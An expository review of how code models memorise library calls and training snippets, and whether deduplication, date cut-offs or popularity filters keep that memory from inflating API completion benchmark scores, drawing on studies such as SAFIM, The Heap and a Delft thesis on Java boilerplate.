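# Memorised library calls in code-model benchmarks, and whether excluding popular APIs removes their effect

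## What an API completion benchmark measures, and when memory distorts it

A software library is ready-made code that other programs can use. Its application programming interface (API) is the set of functions, classes and parameters through which programs use it. A library call is one use of a library function, written with the function's name and arguments. Code models are language models trained on large amounts of source code, much of it public, to predict what comes next in a file or what belongs in a gap. An API completion benchmark gives a code model code with a library call missing and scores the call the model supplies.

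Popular libraries appear often in training data, so a model may supply the right call from memory. A high score is then poor evidence of how the model would perform on a library it has rarely or never seen in training. An obvious remedy is a popularity filter, which removes benchmark items whose API or library is common. Whether that helps depends on the kind of memory the model is using and on the claim the score has to support.

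Editors were suggesting API calls before today's models existed. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) noted in *Revisiting, Benchmarking and Exploring API Recommendation* that Java's standard library alone has more than 30,000 APIs, too many for any developer to know. Svyatkovskiy, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Neural Code Completion*, gave an example using jax, then a young numerical library. A developer assigning a value to a variable named `array_inner_product` has typed `array1` and a full stop. A traditional editor would list every permissible method alphabetically, but the variable's name makes `dot`, which computes an inner product, the likely choice. Earlier learning-based tools mostly missed such clues, and they needed many example uses of an API before they could suggest it.

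### One item from source file to score

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the SAFIM benchmark in *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks*. For part of it, they deliberately chose popular libraries in four programming languages. The Python list has NumPy, Pandas, Statsmodels, scikit-learn, Matplotlib, NLTK, Gensim, XGBoost, PyTorch and Hugging Face Transformers; the others include Apache Commons for Java, Boost for C++ and Newtonsoft.Json for C#. They then searched GitHub repositories with more than ten stars for files that call these libraries, and dropped files that had no comments or documentation.

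All the files date from between 1 April 2022 and 1 January 2023. This period starts just after the cut-off of The Stack, a large public corpus of code, and after the September 2021 cut-off that Gong and colleagues give for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, it overlaps with the training data of CodeLLaMa and DeepSeekCoder, which they also tested. They checked whether this mattered by testing on newer problems, but only for the algorithmic part of SAFIM, which comes from programming contests. They did not check the API part, which has only 310 of the benchmark's 17,720 items.

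Gong and colleagues' example item is a Python file that sets up part of a language model in PyTorch. A comment introduces a word embedding and a learned positional embedding. Variables hold the vocabulary size (`n_words`), the maximum input length (`max_len`) and the vector width (`d_model`). PyTorch's `nn.Embedding` creates a lookup table, taking the number of rows as its first argument and the width of each row as its second. The file already contains the table for words, `nn.Embedding(n_words, d_model)`. The code model being tested has to fill in the table beside it, for positions, and the correct answer is `nn.Embedding(max_len, d_model)`.

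The prompt normally contains the code on both sides of the gap and a marker where the call should go. Gong and colleagues also added hints as comments near the calls, so that a human could solve each item from the prompt alone. Since models often keep writing after the answer, a program trims the output to the first complete expression that fits the gap, then compares it with the original call. Each model gets one attempt per item, and its score is the share it gets right. Scores on the API items ranged from 26.5% for the smallest CodeGen model to 75.2% for the largest DeepSeekCoder, with GPT-4 at 62.6%. With only 310 items, the top score has a margin of error of about five points either way from the choice of items alone.

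A more recent benchmark, *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026), works in much the same way. It covers PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, which were chosen after a review of roughly 70,000 dependency files on GitHub because they are heavily used and their APIs keep changing. In one item, a training script checks whether an option named `compile` is on, prints a message that it is compiling the model, and breaks off after `model = torch.`, where the answer is `torch.compile`. Only the function's name is scored, not its arguments. Someone who had never heard of `torch.compile` could still make a decent guess from the line above.

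### What counts as a correct call

Exact match, the strictest rule, compares the completion with the original text. It is also the most common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found exact matching, alone or with other metrics, in 81.3% of them. SAFIM's API items use syntactic match, which compares the structure of the code and so treats `func(a, b=1, c=2)` and `func(a, c=2, b=1)` as equal. Valid invocation is looser and accepts any call that the function's signature permits. The signature is the function's list of parameters, with their order and default values. Running tests means executing the program and checking its behaviour. The table applies the four rules to some possible answers to the embedding item.

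| Completion | Exact match | Syntactic match | Valid invocation | Running tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `nn.Embedding(max_len, d_model)` | right | right | right | right |
| `nn.Embedding(max_len,d_model)` (no space) | wrong | right | right | right |
| `nn.Embedding(max_len, embedding_dim=d_model)` | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| `nn.Embedding(d_model, max_len)` | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

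The third completion does the same thing as the original, but a matcher that looks only at syntax cannot detect this, because the equivalence depends on PyTorch's signature. The fourth is a legal call that builds a table of the wrong shape. Exact match therefore rewards reproducing the original text, and syntactic match does so almost as much, since it allows only some differences in formatting. Gong and colleagues accept this because calls to outside libraries often have side effects or depend on an environment that is hard to recreate for a test.

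Valid invocation measures knowledge of the signature but does not measure whether the call serves its purpose. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) uses a version in which a program parses the completed call and binds it to the library's real signature. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025) counts arguments that violate a web service's specification, and finds that 6% to 31% of generated arguments did so even when the models had the correct address to call.

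Tests come closest to measuring what a programmer cares about, but a model can pass them by avoiding the library and writing the function by hand. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a monitor that checks whether the program called the target API, and in the same way as the reference solution. This makes the result depend partly on the reference solution again.

Looser scoring removes the advantage that memorised wording has over an equally good answer worded differently. It cannot show where an answer came from, and a call copied word for word from training data passes under all four scoring rules.

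### Four ways to get a call right

A model can complete the embedding item correctly in at least four ways. It may copy a memorised snippet, having stored this file or a near copy of it. It may recall the API's signature, having learned that `nn.Embedding` takes the number of rows and then the width, and fill in the right variables. It may produce the call that most often follows a word embedding in code of this kind. Or it may infer the call from the code given, since the neighbouring line shows the function and the order of its arguments, the comment mentions positions, and `max_len` is the variable that fits.

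A model can produce the same text by copying or by guessing. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reciting sequences that occur many times in training data from reconstructing predictable templates. A model that has learned a template can reproduce a sequence perfectly even if that sequence was never in its training data. The paper's test for templates covers only simple repetition and counting, so it does not measure guesses about library calls. The distinction still applies to them, because a model can guess the most common call without having stored any particular file.

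Current models may still copy code from memory. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild whole code bases from a specification, compared the models' output with the original repositories. It found the strongest signs of memorisation in Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but a large overlap with the original code was far from a guarantee that a model had solved the task.

Signature recall is easier to isolate, because a tester can remove the surrounding code. Cipollone and colleagues gave models only the name of an API and a library version, and asked them to write the signature. They scored the parameters by F1, which falls for both missing and invented parameters. GPT-5.5 scored 95.7 out of 100 on PyTorch APIs that had stayed the same across versions and 86.1 on those that had changed. Recent models clearly carry a lot of library knowledge in their weights. In the same experiments,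 models that chose the wrong API tended to fall back on frequently used ones that exist in most versions of the library, which suggests guessing.

A model can know an API's signature and still use it incorrectly. Liu and colleagues collected tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had failed in all three unaided attempts. The model solved 43.0% of them when given the target API's name and signature, and 67.2% when given usage examples instead. The remaining failures included wrong arguments and faulty code around an acceptable call. Seeing an API in use therefore gives a model much more than its parameter list, and a benchmark built on popular libraries draws on knowledge of both signatures and usage.

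A model can also use several of these routes in a single answer, and the score combines them. Gong and colleagues' results hint that context matters. StarCoder, whose training data ended in March 2022, scored 50.6% on the API items when it saw only the code before the gap and 68.1% when it also saw the code after it. Copying the test files is unlikely to explain the difference, since they date from after the training data ended. But the extra lines could help a model infer the call or recognise a familiar pattern, and the scores do not separate the two.

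Cipollone and colleagues try to infer from benchmark scores how models reach their answers, with mixed success. Adding a short description of the target function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. They take this as a sign that models retrieve knowledge and do not merely match memorised code. The gain does show that the description helped models solve some items they had missed with code alone, but it is not evidence of how they solved the items they already got right.

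They also argue that memorisation would give flat scores across library versions, whereas scores on changing APIs fall towards the newest releases. This argument seems weak, because they attribute the fall to less code using the newer versions being available at training time, and a model that relied on memorised code would show the same decline. They concede that they cannot rule out contamination, the presence of test items or near copies in the training data.

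### When memory becomes a confound

For a programmer who works with PyTorch, a model that has memorised PyTorch's signatures is a better tool. Looking signatures up is only a partial substitute because, as Cipollone and colleagues point out, even a model working as an agent writes hundreds of calls per file in one pass and consults documentation only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch items, it never used the tool.

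A confound is a factor other than the ability under test that also affects the score, so identifying one requires first stating which ability is under test. Bean and colleagues discuss this as construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. If a task needs background knowledge that it does not aim to measure, they recommend testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores. They also warn that memorised "closely-related information" can undermine a result just as leaked test items can, when it matters how the model reaches its answer.

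In API completion, a model's memory of a library confounds a claim when it raises the benchmark score more than it would raise performance on the code the claim is about.

If the claim is that a model will write correct PyTorch calls in new programs, recalling signatures and knowing which call usually comes next are not confounds, because they help as much there as on the test. But copying the test file from memory is, because the programmer's own file will be different. If the claim is about libraries the model has not seen, recalled signatures and library-specific habits don't help, so whatever they added to the score is misleading. If the claim is that the model reasons from context, recall is a confound even on PyTorch, because the claim concerns how the model arrives at the call.

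A toy calculation gives an idea of the size. Let $m$ be the share of items that a model can answer from memory, and $r$ its success rate when it has to work a call out from the context, the same for every item. Its score is

$$s = m + (1 - m)\,r$$

A model with $m = 0.6$ and $r = 0.4$ scores 76%, as does one with $m = 0.2$ and $r = 0.7$. On a library that neither has seen, with equally informative context, the first would drop to 40% and the second to 70%. The inflation is $s - r = m(1 - r)$, so memory distorts the result only on items that the model would otherwise have got wrong. If the claim were about the popular library, neither score would be inflated. Real items are not this uniform, and $m$ and $r$ are hard to observe separately.

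In a related task, answering questions about code, whether memory is a problem depends on what the score is claimed to measure. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested models on questions about code repositories taken from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Some replies repeated the accepted answers almost verbatim, and accuracy dropped substantially when the prompt told the models to ignore what they already knew, though that instruction may have disturbed more than memory. Remembered answers still help someone with the same question, and they mislead only if the score is taken to measure program comprehension, which is the danger the study describes.

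SAFIM's stated aim for its API items is to test "API knowledge and the ability to integrate such knowledge with code context". A list of popular libraries is a sensible choice for testing API knowledge. A single pass rate is not enough to measure the ability to integrate that knowledge with context, because DeepSeekCoder's 75.2% could come from very different mixtures of $m$ and $r$.

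## How often code models reproduce memorised snippets

Researchers have measured copying more directly than the other three ways to get a call right. Most of them were concerned with copyright and privacy, not benchmark scores, so they looked for long stretches of code that a model repeats from its training data. They report rates from under 1% to well over half. Much of the variation comes from which snippets they tested and what they counted as a copy.

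### Two definitions of memorisation

A common test gives a model the start of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, use a standard definition. Let $p$ be a passage of $k$ tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes), and let $s$ be a string. Then $s$ is extractable with $k$ tokens of context from a model $f$ if some such $p$ satisfies

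$$(p \,\|\, s) \in D \quad\text{and}\quad f(p) = s$$

where $D$ is the training data, $p \,\|\, s$ is $p$ followed by $s$, and $f$ uses greedy decoding, which means that it picks the most probable token at every step.

Anyone with the training data can check this, but the test misses many memorised passages, including those the model reproduces with one comma changed and those it would reproduce only from a longer prompt. The test also counts continuations that a model could produce without memorising them. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that ends in `range(10`. A competent code model will add the closing bracket whether or not it has seen the file.

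Counterfactual memorisation deals with this by asking what would have happened without the example. Take a training set $X$ and an example $x$ in it, split into a prompt $x_p$ and a target $x_t$. Train one model, $f_1$, on all of $X$, and a control model, $f_2$, on $X$ without $x$. Then $x$ is counterfactually memorised if, under greedy decoding,

$$f_1(x_p) = x_t \quad\text{and}\quad f_2(x_p) \neq x_t$$

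Pappu and colleagues also count a completion as a match if its edit distance from the target is at most 10% of the text's length. They use a single control model that has seen none of the tested examples, because training a separate control for each example would take far too much compute.

The strict definition, which leaves out one example at a time, undercounts code that appears in many files, and this matters for library calls. If a thousand files contain the same line, a control model trained without one of them still produces it, so the line doesn't count as memorised even if both models have memorised it. Extractability errs in the other direction by overcounting predictable code.

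### The first studies

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, sampled 20,000 outputs from CodeParrot, a Python model with 1.5 billion weights, without giving it any code to continue. In these outputs they found 40,125 distinct passages of at least six lines that also appeared word for word in its training data. About 57% of the outputs contained such a passage, compared with 43% for a version with 110 million weights.

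Much of the reproduced text was boilerplate. In a sample of 381 passages, 216 contained licence or copyright notices, 129 contained import statements and only 25 contained method calls (a passage could fall into several categories). The number with method calls rose to 60 when the model continued function definitions from files outside its training data, which is closer to how programmers use it. Yang and colleagues had no control model, so they counted a block of imports as memorised even if many Python programmers would write the same one.

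The best-known figure from this period comes from *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, in which Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) found that the largest CodeGen model for Python, with 16 billion weights, reproduced 47.1% of the passages they tested. They took passages from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub, and kept 1,000 that a CodeGen model with about 2 billion weights had already completed correctly from 100 tokens of context. They then gave a range of models only 50 tokens. The figure is therefore a rate among passages that a smaller model of the same family was known to reproduce, and is weak evidence of how often models reproduce Python code in general.

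The share of passages that CodeGen's Python models reproduced rose with model size, from 10.1% at 350 million weights to 30.3% at 2 billion, 38.2% at 6 billion and 47.1% at 16 billion. The largest model also reproduced 93% of the passages that the smallest did, so a bigger model reproduces most of what a smaller one does and adds other passages.

On a similar set of English passages, the best model reached 77.9%, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues concluded that code models memorise at a lower rate than natural-language models. The comparison is weak because ambiguous cases had been removed from the English set but not from the code set. A code model could therefore continue an opening with a different passage from its training data and be marked wrong. Al-Kaswan and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and also suggest that the regular structure of code leaves less to memorise. That would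 fit their finding that models reproduced dictionaries and other blocks of data more often than ordinary program logic.

### What repetition does

Yang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between how often a memorised passage occurred in the training data and how often it appeared in CodeParrot's outputs. Salerno and colleagues could examine repetition more closely because they did part of the training themselves. They fine-tuned (further trained) StarCoder2, an open code model that comes in three sizes, on 20,000 Java files. The files came from repositories whose licences had excluded them from StarCoder2's original training data, and the dataset's creators had removed near copies of anything in The Stack.

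The test gave the model 100 tokens and required the next 50 to match exactly. The table shows results for the largest version, with 15 billion weights, on 1,000 passages per row.

| Times the passage occurs in the fine-tuning files | Reproduced before fine-tuning | Reproduced after fine-tuning | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% | 27.7 |
| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% | 41.7 |
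| More than 3 | 30.0% | 60.9% | 30.9 |

The model is almost five times as likely to reproduce a passage that appears twice in the fine-tuning files as one that appears once. But it also produced 30% of the most repeated passages before it was fine-tuned on those files. It may have seen the same text elsewhere. Licence notices, which read the same wherever they appear, made up 31% of the passages that Salerno and colleagues sorted by type. Or it may have guessed, since Java code is repetitive. The increase in the share of passages reproduced after fine-tuning is therefore a better estimate of memorisation from these files than the total, which includes passages the model could already produce. That increase is a rough counterfactual measure.

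Salerno and colleagues report that smaller models memorise more of their fine-tuning data, which would reverse the usual pattern, but their figures support this only for passages that occur more than three times. On those passages, the 3-billion-weight model gained 36.8 points and the largest model gained 30.9. The largest model gained more on passages that occur once, twice or three times.

They also tested StarCoder2 on its original training data, using passages with more than three duplicates. The largest model reproduced 45.5% of these passages when given 100 tokens of context and 54.9% when given 250. With 100 tokens, it reproduced 81% of the data blocks and 76% of the licences, but only 35% of the ordinary code, the category closest to library calls. Fine-tuning on other Java files reduced the rate with 250 tokens from 54.9% to 23.5%. The model may still have memorised the passages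 it no longer reproduced, since greedy decoding reveals only the most probable continuation.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that removing duplicate files from the training data made little difference to how many test passages Pythia, a family of English-language models, reproduced. The largest model reproduced 72.8% of the passages when trained on the full data and 71.8% when trained on deduplicated data. One likely reason is that deduplication compared whole files, so it did not remove licence notices repeated across different files. Set-up code for a popular library can survive in the same way.

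### Rare and complex snippets

Models also reproduce snippets that are neither common nor simple. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) fine-tuned six code models on 25 popular Python repositories that were newer than any of the models. They first removed exact and near duplicates, then tested 3,000 passages of 100 tokens, using the first half of each as the prompt. They discarded passages that a model could already reproduce before fine-tuning. They counted both exact copies and "fuzzy" ones, which score above 0.85 on CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity in wording, syntax and data flow.

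Licence notices were the most commonly memorised snippets. Among the types of code, import statements were by far the most common, followed by control flow (conditions and loops), mostly as fuzzy matches. More frequent snippets had higher odds of being memorised, with an odds ratio of 3.17 in the analysis of broad categories and 8.91 in the analysis of code types. More complex snippets, measured by how poorly they compress, had lower odds, with ratios of 0.60 and 0.38. But the memorised snippets also included complex and less common ones, so dropping frequent snippets from a test would remove many memorised items but not all. A snippet can also be rare even if it uses a common API.

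Catal and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with differential privacy, which adds noise and limits how much any one training example can change the model. Even at the weakest privacy setting, memorised import statements almost disappeared and memorised licences fell by about 70%, while scores on HumanEval, a standard test of code generation, did not change significantly. Memorised control flow fell by only about 20%. Perhaps many of the control-flow matches never depended on particular training files, since each model had five tries at a passage and a fuzzy match was enough.

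*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) provides similar evidence from Comma, an open general language model. It traced copied spans of at least 50 tokens in Comma's outputs back to the training data. When Comma wrote without a prompt, the first 50 tokens of the longest copied span occurred at least 100 times in the training data in 40% of cases, and only once in 18% of cases. This does not mean that any given rare passage is likely to be reproduced, because text that occurs once presumably makes up far more of the training data than text that occurs a hundred times. In the experiment by Salerno and colleagues, the rate for text that occurred once was 7.5%.

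### The same logic in different code

A model can also memorise what a function does but write it differently, which a text comparison will often miss. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in four open models and five programming languages. It compared a version of each model saved before a late stage of training with one saved after it, using the earlier version as the control.

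They selected functions of 10 to 50 lines from the data used in that late stage, keeping only those with logic that an owner might want to protect. Each model saw the function's signature and some of the code before it, and wrote the body. An AI coding agent then devised ten test inputs and ran both the original function $x$ and the generated one $x^{*}$ on them. The functional similarity is the share of inputs $I_k$ on which the two behave identically:

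$$\mathrm{SIM}(x, x^{*}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{Exec}(x, I_k) = \mathrm{Exec}(x^{*}, I_k)\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{Exec}$ covers returned values, errors and side effects such as written files. A function counted as functionally memorised if the later model version reached a similarity of at least 0.8, the earlier version did not, and the wording differed substantially from the original.

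Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met this standard, and 0.3% to 1.0% were near-verbatim copies that only the later version produced. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later version wrote the same logic with a different structure, and its code agreed with the original on 80% of inputs, while the earlier version's code agreed on none. The function's signature does not reveal the city values, so the later version is unlikely to have matched them through coding skill.

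On one set of Python functions, the later version of the largest model wrote near-verbatim copies of 1.6%, but the earlier version already did so for 1.2%. With the control, only 0.5% counted as counterfactually memorised, about a third of the raw rate. The control can overcount memorisation because the later version had trained on more than the tested functions, so it may simply have improved at programming. It can also undercount because the earlier version had seen some of the test code, so the comparison misses anything that version had already memorised.

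Memorisation also increased with model size and repetition in this study. The model with 32 billion weights had functional memorisation rates 20% to 70% higher than its 7-billion-weight counterpart. Python functions that the larger model reproduced nearly word for word had an average of 4.8 near copies in the training data, compared with 0.2 for functions it did not reproduce. Functions it reproduced only in behaviour had an average of 83 matches with similar meaning but different wording, compared with 14 for those it did not reproduce. A popular library gives a model similar exposure, since many different programs use it for similar purposes. But the study's selection favours distinctive logic, so its rates are probably a poor guide to routine code made up of standard calls.

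### Copying under ordinary prompts

Models also copy training data when the prompt doesn't contain the start of a training file. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave 3,696 everyday writing requests to the chat models of the time. Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the text in the answers consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared verbatim in a large collection of web text.

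Six of the nine longest matches that Aerni and colleagues examined contained code, although none of the requests was explicitly a coding task. Some requests did ask for technical tutorials. One 1,024-character match came from a tutorial on setting up Nginx, a web server. Some matches were boilerplate, such as the five function calls needed to start an application with Socket.io, a library for live communication between browsers and servers. Others had variable names and comments too specific to match by chance.

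The 50-character threshold catches both kinds, and Aerni and colleagues concede that they cannot cleanly separate them. They found better evidence of memorisation in news articles written by the models, which overlapped with web text almost twice as much for events before the models' training cut-off as for later ones.

*E2E-SWE* measured, for thirteen current models, the share of 12-token sequences in the generated code base that also occur in the original repository. The three Claude models with the most overlap each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, while eight models never did. There was no control model, but the other models are a rough substitute, because all of them should show such overlap if the specifications alone forced it. GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded 14.4% and still solved 61.2% of the tasks, so a model can do well on this benchmark with little copying. The three Claude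 models' success rates on high-overlap tasks differed from their rates on the other tasks by −0.6, +9.6 and +5.3 percentage points. These differences are hard to interpret because the high-overlap tasks may have been easier or harder to begin with.

### Why single calls are harder to test

Library calls are much shorter than the passages in these studies. Yang and colleagues required six lines, Salerno and colleagues 50 tokens, and Aerni and colleagues 50 characters. The call in the embedding item, `nn.Embedding(max_len, d_model)`, is 30 characters long, or about ten tokens. The answer to the `torch.compile` item is a single name.

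Pappu and colleagues studied memorisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on scores that reflect people's preferences. They excluded targets under 10 tokens, because a model can match these without having memorised anything, and targets that closely resembled something in the prompt. On the main set of remaining examples, a model with 1.8 billion weights memorised 17.6% when they fine-tuned it on the examples directly, and 0.9% when they used the targets only to train the separate model that gives the scores. The embedding item would be borderline on length, and would probably be excluded for resembling its prompt, because the neighbouring line contains most of the answer.

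Exact-match rates for the same model will usually fall as the passage gets longer. For example, if a model gets each token right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it completes a 10-token call correctly with probability $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$ and a 50-token passage with probability $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. Real tokens are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. A model may fail on a long passage even though it has memorised every call in it, and may complete a short call without having memorised it. The published rates therefore cannot be converted into a rate for single calls, or even into an upper or lower limit on that rate.

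A control model could in principle settle the matter, but for a popular API it would have to be trained without any code that uses that API. Leaving out a single file would not be enough. None of these studies trained such a control, and training a large one would be expensive, which is one reason to change the test items instead, for example by renaming the functions in them.

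## Repeated usage patterns that survive deduplication and date cut-offs

Benchmark builders have two easier ways to keep memorised code out of a test: dropping every test file that has a copy in the training data, or using only code that is newer than the model. Both methods filter whole files or repositories, but an API benchmark tests single calls. Programmers write the same calls in new files every day, so memorised calls can remain in the test.

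A boilerplate usage pattern is a sequence of calls that programs using an API repeat in nearly the same form. For example, code that closes Android's `ProgressDialog`, which shows a waiting message while a task runs, often checks first that the dialog is still on the screen: `if (this.dialog.isShowing()) { this.dialog.dismiss(); }`. A model that has seen this pattern in many programs can complete it in a new one, even if the new program was written after the model's training data was collected.

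### What a duplicate filter compares

In *The Heap*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of code in 57 languages for testing models on files they have not seen. They took the code from repositories whose licences require anyone who redistributes it to share their changes, which makes it unattractive as training data. They also compared every file with five public collections of code, including The Stack and The Stack v2.

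Before comparing, they stripped out comments and white space, so that a different licence notice could not hide a copy. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's content, identifies exact copies. To find near copies, they split each file into overlapping fragments of seven characters and estimated the Jaccard similarity of the two files' fragment sets, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

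Two files count as near copies if their Jaccard similarity $J$ exceeds 0.7. If they have the same number of distinct fragments and share a fraction $s$ of them, then $J = s/(2-s)$, so they must share more than 82% to exceed the threshold. If they share only a usage pattern that makes up 5% of each file, $J$ is about 0.03 and they don't count as near copies.

Katzy and colleagues mark duplicates but leave them in the dataset so users can choose what to exclude. They warn that duplicates may remain below the file level, and suggest that Java, which relies heavily on boilerplate, may need a further step to remove common phrases.

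Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured some of the repetition that remains after a filter of this kind. In the median repository of 306 sampled, 4.5% of the source code still lay in passages of at least 128 bytes that also occurred in the repository's other files. That figure leaves out repetition between repositories and anything shorter than 128 bytes, such as the call in the embedding item. Chopra also cites a 2010 study by Gabel and Su, who found code largely redundant at the scale of one to seven lines, so a filter that removed every file containing a familiar line would leave very little to test on.

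### Boilerplate around eight Java APIs

*Data Hound*, a 2025 student thesis by Minkov at Delft University of Technology, tested whether usage patterns of eight Java APIs make parts of The Heap easier for code models. Minkov found the patterns with a modified version of MARBLE, a tool that mines frequent sequences of API calls and then filters the candidates using the code's syntax tree. The table gives the number of files in The Heap that use each API and the number in which the tool found a pattern.

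| API | Files using it | Files with a pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| `java.io.BufferedReader` | 49,161 | 10,174 | 20.7% |
| `javax.xml.parsers` | 13,667 | 1,352 | 9.9% |
| `javax.xml.transform` | 8,876 | 764 | 8.6% |
| `android.database.sqlite` | 7,979 | 1,433 | 18.0% |
| `android.app.ProgressDialog` | 5,147 | 1,871 | 36.4% |
| `com.squareup.picasso` | 2,032 | 92 | 4.5% |
| `java.beans.PropertyChangeSupport` | 1,973 | 32 | 1.6% |
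| `android.support.v4.app.ActivityCompat` | 1,630 | 826 | 50.7% |

Minkov reports 80,465 files in total, of which 16,544, or about 21%, contain a pattern. However, the table's rows add up to 90,465, which would lower the share to 18%. The text also gives the highest share, about 51%, to `ProgressDialog`, but by these counts it belongs to `ActivityCompat`. `ActivityCompat` is the least used of the eight APIs, so removing popular APIs from a test could leave in the one whose files most often contain a pattern.

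Files containing a pattern make up only 0.3% of the Java files in The Heap, but the search covered just eight APIs. The pattern usually takes up no more than 5% of its file. The file with the most boilerplate was 77% boilerplate, and two files that shared that much and nothing else would have a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.63.

Minkov tested three small models: SmolLM (135 million parameters), StarCoder2 (3 billion) and Mellum (4 billion). All three had trained on The Stack v2, and Mellum had also trained on undisclosed data. The tests compared Java methods that contain a pattern against other methods from the same files. The baseline came from 10,000 files that use none of thirteen APIs known for boilerplate.

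In the simplest test, the model reads a method from its first token and predicts each next token. StarCoder2 predicted 80.1% of tokens correctly in methods with a pattern, 72.2% in other methods from the same files and 67.9% in the baseline. For SmolLM, the figures were 67.0%, 58.2% and 53.0%. The samples were small (600 files per group for StarCoder2 and 1,000 for SmolLM), but Minkov puts the standard errors below one percentage point.

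The patterns themselves probably cannot explain the whole gap. On average they make up 21% of the methods that contain them. If StarCoder2 predicted every token of a pattern correctly and the rest of the method at the 72.2% rate, it would reach

$$0.21 + 0.79 \times 0.722 \approx 0.78,$$

which is still short of 80.1%. The estimate is rough, because the 21% is an average share of characters, not tokens. But it suggests that the rest of the code in these methods is easier to predict too. Perhaps the methods are longer, which gives the model more to go on by the time it reaches the later tokens, or perhaps routine calls tend to sit among other routine code.

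StarCoder2 also scored 4.3 points above the baseline on the other methods in the same files. Minkov concludes that deleting the methods that contain boilerplate would reduce the bias but not remove it.

### Predicting lines and whole methods

A second test was to predict the next line of code from up to ten lines of context. It used larger samples, with 10,000 files per group. The table shows how often the predicted line exactly matched the real one.

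| Line to predict | Preceding lines | SmolLM | StarCoder2 | Mellum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | with boilerplate | 30.8% | 58.5% | 56.6% |
| Boilerplate | without | 30.5% | 51.8% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary | with boilerplate | 18.1% | 39.9% | 39.0% |
| Ordinary | without | 25.1% | 44.4% | 44.1% |
| Ordinary, baseline files | without | 25.8% | 47.2% | 45.5% |

The thesis's definitions of the two column labels would swap the second and third rows, but its discussion of the results mostly fits the order shown here. If they were swapped, a boilerplate line after ordinary code would be harder to predict than a baseline line, which would contradict the thesis's main conclusion.

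On the interpretation used here, boilerplate lines are easier for all three models. Ordinary lines are harder after boilerplate than after other code, by 4.5 points for StarCoder2. According to Minkov, this is because the model tends to continue the pattern after the programmer has stopped. Familiar patterns can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on where the benchmark places its gaps.

The advantage disappeared when the models had to write a whole method body from the signature alone. StarCoder2 reproduced 0.4% of the bodies that contained a pattern, compared with 0.7% in each of the other groups. Mellum reproduced none, compared with 1.8% of the other methods in the same files and 0.8% of the baseline. This is unsurprising, since a method's name and parameters seldom indicate which library calls its author chose, and most of the body is not boilerplate.

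When the models could also see the rest of the file, Mellum's rates rose to 10.1% for bodies with a pattern, 6.2% for other methods in the same files and 4.3% for the baseline. StarCoder2's rates barely differed across the three groups, at 1.5%, 1.4% and 1.0%. Mellum scored 0.333 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, which is about 5 points above the baseline. The thesis mistakenly describes this score as a gain of 33 points.

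Minkov attributes the gains to memorisation of common patterns, but the same gains would appear if the models had merely learned how Java programmers usually write. Whole-file contamination could also explain them, because The Heap marks duplicates without removing them and the thesis does not mention excluding them.

### How much of the boilerplate the models had memorised

Minkov tested for memorisation more directly with an extractability test that used a short target. Each model was given 64 tokens from a method containing a pattern, and the test checked whether it produced the next 16 exactly. Minkov then looked up 50 exact continuations per model in an index of The Stack v2 to check whether the passages were in the training data.

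| Model | Exact continuations | Found whole, of 50 | Found at least in part, of 50 | Implied share found whole | Implied share found at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM | 3.3% | 28 | 40 | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| StarCoder2 | 10.8% | 22 | 43 | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| Mellum | 23.9% | 13 | 33 | 6.2% | 15.8% |

The last two columns multiply the rate of exact continuations by the fraction of checked passages that were found. The thesis's headline claim that models partially memorise "up to 16%" of boilerplate code comes from Mellum's result, $0.239 \times 33/50 \approx 0.158$. Counting only passages found whole gives about 6%. Because only 50 passages were checked, that figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%.

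The 6% figure seems the better estimate, because a corpus as large as The Stack v2 will contain some part of almost any routine piece of Java, whether or not a model has memorised it. However, Minkov notes that the index was out of date, so it may have missed some passages.

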